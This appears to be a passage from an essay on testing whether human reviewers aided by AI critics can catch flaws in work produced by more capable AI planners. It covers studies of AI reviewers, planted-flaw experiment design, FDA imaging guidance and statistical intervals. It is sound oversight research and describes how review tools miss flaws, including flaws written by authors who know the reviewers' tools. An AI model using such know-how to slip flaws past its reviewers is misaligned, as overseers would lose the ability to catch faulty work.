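Current AI critics can find real problems in work that resembles a plan much more than a short Python program does. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals were correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI systems that read the same manuscripts. On a combined measure, a system based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

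These figures describe the criticisms reviewers made, not the share of flaws they caught. Nobody had planted flaws in the papers, so a serious problem that every reviewer missed wouldn't count against any of them. Planting confirmed flaws in similar manuscripts would show how many the AI systems and the experts each catch. Reviewers of a plan would also have to judge work that hasn't happened yet, whereas these papers reported finished work with data.

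The AI systems shared weaknesses, such as limited knowledge of a subfield's methods and a tendency to lose track of long material spread over several files. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. A second AI critic will therefore tend to add less than its individual score suggests. A superhuman planner could also write longer and more specialised plans than any of these manuscripts, and the critics already have trouble with long, specialised material.

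### If the tools improve along with the planner

Institutions will get better tools as planners improve. McAleese and colleagues expect language models and critics to keep improving while human intelligence doesn't, which they see as a reason to build better critics. AI systems have already found bugs in software that people had tested for years. Training a model specifically for criticism can also help a great deal. From a rough extrapolation, McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without this training would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match their critic on inserted bugs. A critic may therefore be able to keep up with a generally more capable planner.

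The optimistic view also assumes that checking is easier than planning. Saunders and colleagues compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to verify. In one of their tasks, a model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. A critic needs to name only one failing clause, and anyone can confirm the error by reading that clause.

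Many flaws in plans may be easy to recognise once somebody points them out. But to approve a plan, reviewers need to be confident that it contains no serious flaw, and no single observation can establish that. Finding a flaw may take as much knowledge as writing the plan did. Some objections are predictions, for example that a supplier will go bankrupt, so reviewers can't settle them by looking, even after a critic has stated them.

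The evidence on whether critics keep pace is mixed. In the 2022 study, larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they also became better at criticising their own, and the second effect was stronger. The results on artificial tasks such as the logic problem were less clear, and the researchers saw no strong reason to treat the improvement as a general law. They also found signs that models could tell an answer was poor without being able to explain why. This gap didn't shrink in larger models, which matters because a person who has to approve a plan needs the explanation.

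Zhou and colleagues found that better problem-solvers were generally better judges, but on the hardest problems extra ability helped little. When the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a judge than a seven-billion-parameter model. Those judges are old, and newer ones that reason at length or use tools may do better. But the results are a reason not to assume that a stronger critic will always restore the detection rate.

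An experimenter can test the optimistic view by improving the writer and the critic together while keeping the same kind of human reviewers. Suppose reviewers using last year's critic catch 80% of last year's flaws but only 60% of this year's. With the new critic, they catch 78% of this year's flaws. Detection then falls by 20 points if the tools stay fixed, but by only two if the institution updates its critic. The fixed-tool trend is still useful because it shows how much the critic has to improve to keep the detection rate level.

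Reviewers have to understand what the critic tells them. In the earlier formula, *r* is the share of the tools' true alerts that reviewers accept. Suppose a better critic raises *a*, the share of flaws the tools catch, from 0.6 to 0.9, but its objections are so technical that *r* falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If reviewers still catch 30% of the flaws the tools miss, the detection rate falls from 66% to 48%, even though the tool-only run shows a large improvement.

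## Combining the approaches in one flaw set

One experiment can combine a realistic mix of flaws, reintroduced old flaws, flaws written by authors who know the reviewers' tools, and flaws written by models, as long as the experimenter scores each type separately instead of computing a single detection rate for the whole set. The same review sessions can then show how reviewers do in everyday work, what they add to their tools, and how they do against the authors who know those tools.

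### Sorting flaws by what the tools catch

The experimenter first has to specify the tools, their versions and settings, and the time and money they may use, because a flaw is residual only for a particular setup. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a web framework. Of these changes, 55 were wrong but had passed their benchmark's tests. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 33% of the wrong changes at low effort and 55% at high effort. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, similarly found that more reasoning effort raised the share of known bugs that an AI reviewer caught from 36% to 57%, at about 23 times the cost. The experiment should use the level of effort that the institution would pay for.

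The next step is the tool-only run, which the experimenter should repeat several times for fuzzers and AI critics because their results vary. If a tool misses a flaw in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit for its chance of catching that flaw in a single run is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If a tool misses a flaw in every run, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its detection rate is 63% after three runs, 26% after ten and about 10% after thirty. Three misses are therefore weak evidence that the tool can't detect the flaw.

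In the earlier example, the tools caught 60 of 100 flaws. Suppose they catch 45 of these readily (in nearly every run) and the other 15 only with effort (in some runs, or only near the end of the time budget). The remaining 40 are residual. The experimenter also plants another 40 flaws, written by informed authors, and scores them separately. The tools miss these too, but the authors chose them for that reason, so they aren't a sample of what the tools ordinarily miss. A second label can record whether each flaw came from the project's history, a person or a model.

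The reviewers in this example see the saved output of all the runs, so the tools contribute 60 catches. If the institution would run its tools only once, reviewers should see only one run, and catching some of the 15 flaws will then depend on the reviewers. Reviewers who can question a critic may get it to find a flaw that every earlier run missed, so the experimenter should log their questions.

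### Choosing difficult flaws without favouring a tool

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends ways to test whether software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images helps the clinicians who read those images. It isn't binding and covers only radiology, but much of it also applies to experiments with planted flaws.

Because many diseases are rare, the FDA accepts enriched test sets, which contain more diseased cases than a clinic would see. It also accepts stress tests, which add cases difficult for clinicians, such as small polyps in the colon, if the software is meant for such cases. It warns that readers will probably perform differently on these sets than in practice. A stress test can also exaggerate the software's benefit if the software helps most with difficult cases. The FDA does not recommend choosing cases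 by how the software performed on them.

A set that contains only residual flaws breaks this last rule. To follow the rule, the experimenter can choose the 100 flaws by other criteria, such as the kind of defect and its severity, then run the tools and keep every flaw, whether or not the tools catch it. The 40 residual flaws are then a fair sample of what the tools miss among flaws chosen this way. If the experimenter later adds more flaws because the tools miss them, the estimate that tools catch 60% must be calculated from only the original 100.

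Flaws by informed authors also break the rule, so the experimenter should use them only to test people, not to compare tools.

In a companion guidance, the FDA suggests reporting results for an enriched set alongside results for consecutive cases, meaning every eligible case in the order it arrived. A software company could similarly put back its last 50 confirmed bugs, whatever they were, as a rough check on whether the flaws it had chosen were unusually hard.

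### Sound work and false alarms

The set also needs sound work, so that the experimenter can count how often reviewers reject it by mistake. Suppose each of the 100 flaws is in its own code change, the experimenter adds 100 sound changes, and reviewers reject 76 of the flawed changes and 20 of the sound ones. Then 79% of their rejections are right. If only 5% of changes in ordinary work are flawed, 1,000 changes would include 50 flawed ones, and the same reviewers would reject 38 of those and 190 of the 950 sound ones. Only 17% of their rejections would then be right. The experimenter should therefore report both rejection rates (76% and 20%), so that other people can redo this calculation for their own work.

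Reviewers can also raise false alarms about a flawed change, for example by rejecting it for a problem that isn't there. The FDA recommends measuring the software's false alarms separately on normal and abnormal cases, and an experimenter can likewise measure reviewers' false alarms separately on unflawed and flawed changes.

Sound changes should resemble the flawed ones. Zhang and colleagues report that in the AI Cyber Challenge, the sets of changes with planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while those without were 3,200 to over a million. The organisers used the longer ones to look for unknown bugs, so the difference did no harm there. In an experiment with human reviewers, such a difference would let the reviewers recognise the sound changes by length alone.

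Someone also has to check that the supposedly sound work is sound. Shen and colleagues began with 30 changes that had passed both the benchmark's tests and a stricter set, but a later check found three of them wrong. After correcting mistaken labels in both directions, they had 35 correct changes, which the AI reviewers rejected in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%.

### Freezing the set

Before the first review, the experimenter should freeze the flaws, the sound work, the types and the rules for scoring a catch. Otherwise, the experimenter could easily drop a flaw that makes the reviewers look bad, or move it to another type. A trial session with different material can reveal problems in time to fix them. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge held three unscored rounds before the final, and Zhang and colleagues report that changes made after these rounds prevented failures in the final.

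Some mistakes will emerge only after the freeze. Shen and colleagues publicly registered their plan for the main model before its reviews began, but later changed 11 of the 90 labels. They rechecked every label, because rechecking just those the reviewer disagreed with could only have moved the results in the reviewer's favour. They also wrote the rules for the check before rescoring anything, and reported results under both the old and new labels.

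Even then, 32 of the 55 wrong changes failed to show behaviour that the project's written request may not have required. Without those 32, the evidence no longer supported either of the study's hypotheses about accuracy. The experimenter should therefore record, before the freeze, which requirement each flaw breaks.

### How uncertain the reviewers' share is

The reviewers in the example caught 16 of the 40 residual flaws, or 40%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate how far such a rate might be from the true one. For *k* catches out of *n* flaws, the 95% interval is

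[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

where z = 1.96. For 16 out of 40, it runs from about 26% to 55%. The reviewers might be catching a quarter of what their tools miss or more than half of it, which could easily change a decision about whether to rely on them.

The overall detection rate of 76% obscures the uncertainty about the people's performance. If we take the tools' 60% as fixed, the interval for the overall rate runs only from 71% to 82%, because the people's performance affects only 40 of the 100 flaws.

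To narrow the interval for the catch rate on residual flaws to about plus or minus 10 points, the experimenter needs 89 residual flaws if the rate stays near 40%, or 93 if it is 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. If 40% of flaws are residual, getting 89 requires planting about 223 flaws in total. An interval of plus or minus 5 points would take about 366 residual flaws.

Having several people review each flaw also helps, but by less than the number of reviews suggests. If one reviewer misses a flaw, others are more likely to miss it too. Let ρ be the correlation between different reviewers' results on the same flaw. With *m* reviewers for each of *n* flaws, the reviews are worth about

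nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 40 residual flaws and ρ = 0.3, three reviewers per flaw are worth 75 independent reviews and five are worth 91. However many people take part, the figure can't exceed 40/0.3, or about 133.

This formula leaves out differences in skill between reviewers, which widen the interval. The FDA asks for intervals that account for variation among both readers and cases. An experimenter can approximate such an interval by repeatedly sampling the reviewers and the flaws at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rate each time.

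### Estimating the rate in ordinary use

The proportions in the set will rarely match those in ordinary work. If *w<sub>i</sub>* is the expected share of type *i* among the flaws in use, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the detection rate for that type in the experiment, the expected detection rate in use is

D<sub>use</sub> = Σ w<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>

The shares have to add up to 1. Suppose the reviewers accept every true alert and catch 40% of the residual flaws and 20% (8 of 40) of the flaws by informed authors. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumed shares. Its intervals include only the uncertainty about flaws that the tools miss.

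| Situation | Caught readily | Caught with effort | Residual | Informed authors | Detection rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code with many simple flaws | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 88% (85–91%) |
| Same shares as the 100 flaws | 45% | 15% | 40% | 0% | 76% (71–82%) |
| Developers have fixed what tools catch readily | 0% | 27% | 73% | 0% | 56% (46–68%) |
| Developers have fixed everything tools catch | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 40% (26–55%) |
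| The same, but informed authors wrote half the flaws | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 30% (22–41%) |

The same experimental results could give a detection rate of 88% or 30%, depending on the shares chosen. That choice matters much more here than sampling error, and a larger experiment of the same kind would not settle which shares to use.

The share of each kind of flaw matters less when the catch rates for the kinds are closer together. Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. People had found half of the bugs before the code was merged and half afterwards. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the earlier finds and 64.2% of the later ones, or 71.9% overall. If three quarters of the bugs it met in practice were like the later finds, its overall rate would fall only to 68%.

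Institutions rarely know what share of their flaws each type makes up, because their records contain only the flaws that somebody found. Borrowing another institution's figures is risky. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test on one large company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project. An experimenter can report the rate for each type, give a range of results for plausible shares, and say which share affects the result most.

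Reweighting also assumes that the rate for each type stays the same when the mix changes. The rate can change because reviewers rely on their tools more or less, but also because flaws become rarer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all patients had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but the researchers think rarity is the most likely explanation.

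*Impact of prevalence and case distribution in lab-based diagnostic imaging studies* (2019) describes five studies with 20 radiologists each. As cancer became more common in the test set, radiologists caught more cancers but also recalled more healthy patients. Their ability to tell the two groups apart, measured over all possible thresholds, hardly changed, so they seem mainly to have become readier to call something suspicious. If code reviewers behave similarly, an experiment in which half the changes are flawed will overstate how often they catch every type of flaw, and reweighting won't correct this. Experimenters can therefore ask reviewers to accept or reject each item and then rate their confidence, as the FDA suggests for radiologists. Comparisons based on the ratings should depend less on how common flaws are in the set.

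An institution could also copy the hospital's method and slip flawed changes into its reviewers' normal queue, provided the reviewers consent in advance and a safeguard keeps the changes out of the product. This takes longer, but the conditions are much closer to ordinary work.

### Separating what people and tools contribute

A study can separate the contributions of tools and people by comparing three arms: tools alone, people alone, and people with tools. The tool-only run provides the first. The other two should use the same flaws, or at least flaws matched by type, severity and the length of the surrounding work. The table gives possible results for the 100 flaws.

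| Type of flaw | Planted | Tools alone | People alone | People with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught readily by tools | 45 | 45 | 27 | 45 |
| Caught by tools with effort | 15 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Residual | 40 | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 55 | 76 |

People with tools caught 16 more flaws than the tools alone and 21 more than people alone. But people working alone caught 20 residual flaws, four more than people with tools. If the institution had one group review without tools and then added the tools' findings, it could expect 80 catches instead of 76.

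However, the four-flaw difference may be chance. Suppose people working alone caught nine residual flaws that people with tools missed, and missed five that people with tools caught. If tools made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 42% of the time.

If the same people work in both arms, they mustn't recognise flaws from the first arm in the second. The FDA describes a cross-over design in which readers see half the cases with the software and half without, then swap. It recommends at least four weeks between sessions. A reviewer who spent 50 minutes finding a bug may well remember it after a month, so showing each flaw to a given reviewer only once is probably safer. Half the reviewers would have tools for one half of the flaws, and the others would have them for the other half.

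The FDA warns that when people write a review before seeing the tools' output, those who expect help may report less on the first pass, which makes the software look more useful than it is. It suggests withholding the output for some randomly chosen cases and telling readers this only after their first reading. It also notes that the extra time may account for part of the improvement, so the experimenter should compare against people who get the same total time without tools.

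### When a tool changes

Flaws can change type when a tool is updated, sometimes within months. Of the AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested, the best from February 2026 caught 47.7% of their open-source bugs, and the best from July caught 71.9%. The number of missed bugs fell 46%, from 523 to 281. A similar improvement in the example would reduce the 40 residual flaws to about 22.

Suppose the reviewers had caught 10 of the 18 flaws that the new tool now catches. They then caught 6 of the remaining 22, or 27%, with an interval from 13% to 48%. Their detection rate falls even though they are as good as before. If they perform as before on those 22, the overall detection rate rises from 76% to 84%.

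If the experimenter has records of who caught each flaw, they can get these figures by repeating just the tool-only run, but they should check them with at least a small new round of reviews. The records should keep each flaw's old type next to its new one, with the version of the tools that determined it.

The FDA recommends a similar retest when a developer makes a significant change to its software, with the old and new versions run on the same cases if possible. It also recommends comparing both the versions' total scores and the places they mark. After an update, a critic could start catching ten flaws and stop catching ten others, which would change the reviewers' task but leave the critic's overall detection rate the same.

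The FDA prefers new cases when an algorithm has changed, because developers may tune a tool, even unintentionally, to a set they use repeatedly. If developers reuse cases, it recommends drawing them at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each case is used, logging every use, keeping the cases from the people who build the software, and using new readers for each study. It also asks for separate results on old and new cases. If a critic improves on flaws it was tested on before but not on new ones, it has probably adapted to the set.

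### Cost and small groups

The repeated tool runs may be the cheapest part of combining the approaches. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 270 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $23.30 in model fees, or about nine cents each. At that price, ten runs over the example's 140 flawed changes and 100 sound ones would cost about $210. If a person needs 50 minutes for each change, reviewing all 240 once with tools and once without would take 400 hours. An institution that only wants to know how well people perform with tools can skip the reviews without them, which halves that time. Both designs also require writing and validating the flaws, which these figures don't include.

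The objection about small groups is harder to answer. If the experimenter divides the 40 residual flaws into four kinds of ten, and reviewers catch four of each, the interval for each kind runs from about 17% to 69%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the standard formula for error bars usually makes results from small AI tests look far more certain than they are. If reviewers catch five out of five flaws, for example, the standard formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%.

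The experimenter should therefore choose a few types that matter for a decision and plant enough flaws of each. Similarly, the FDA wants results with intervals for important subgroups, but a subgroup has to be large enough for a statistical test only if the developer makes a specific claim about it. A developer who makes several such claims also has to adjust for the greater chance that one of them succeeds by luck. With 40 residual flaws, an experimenter can probably support one rough claim about what people add to their tools, and should use any finer breakdown only as a source of ideas for the next experiment.
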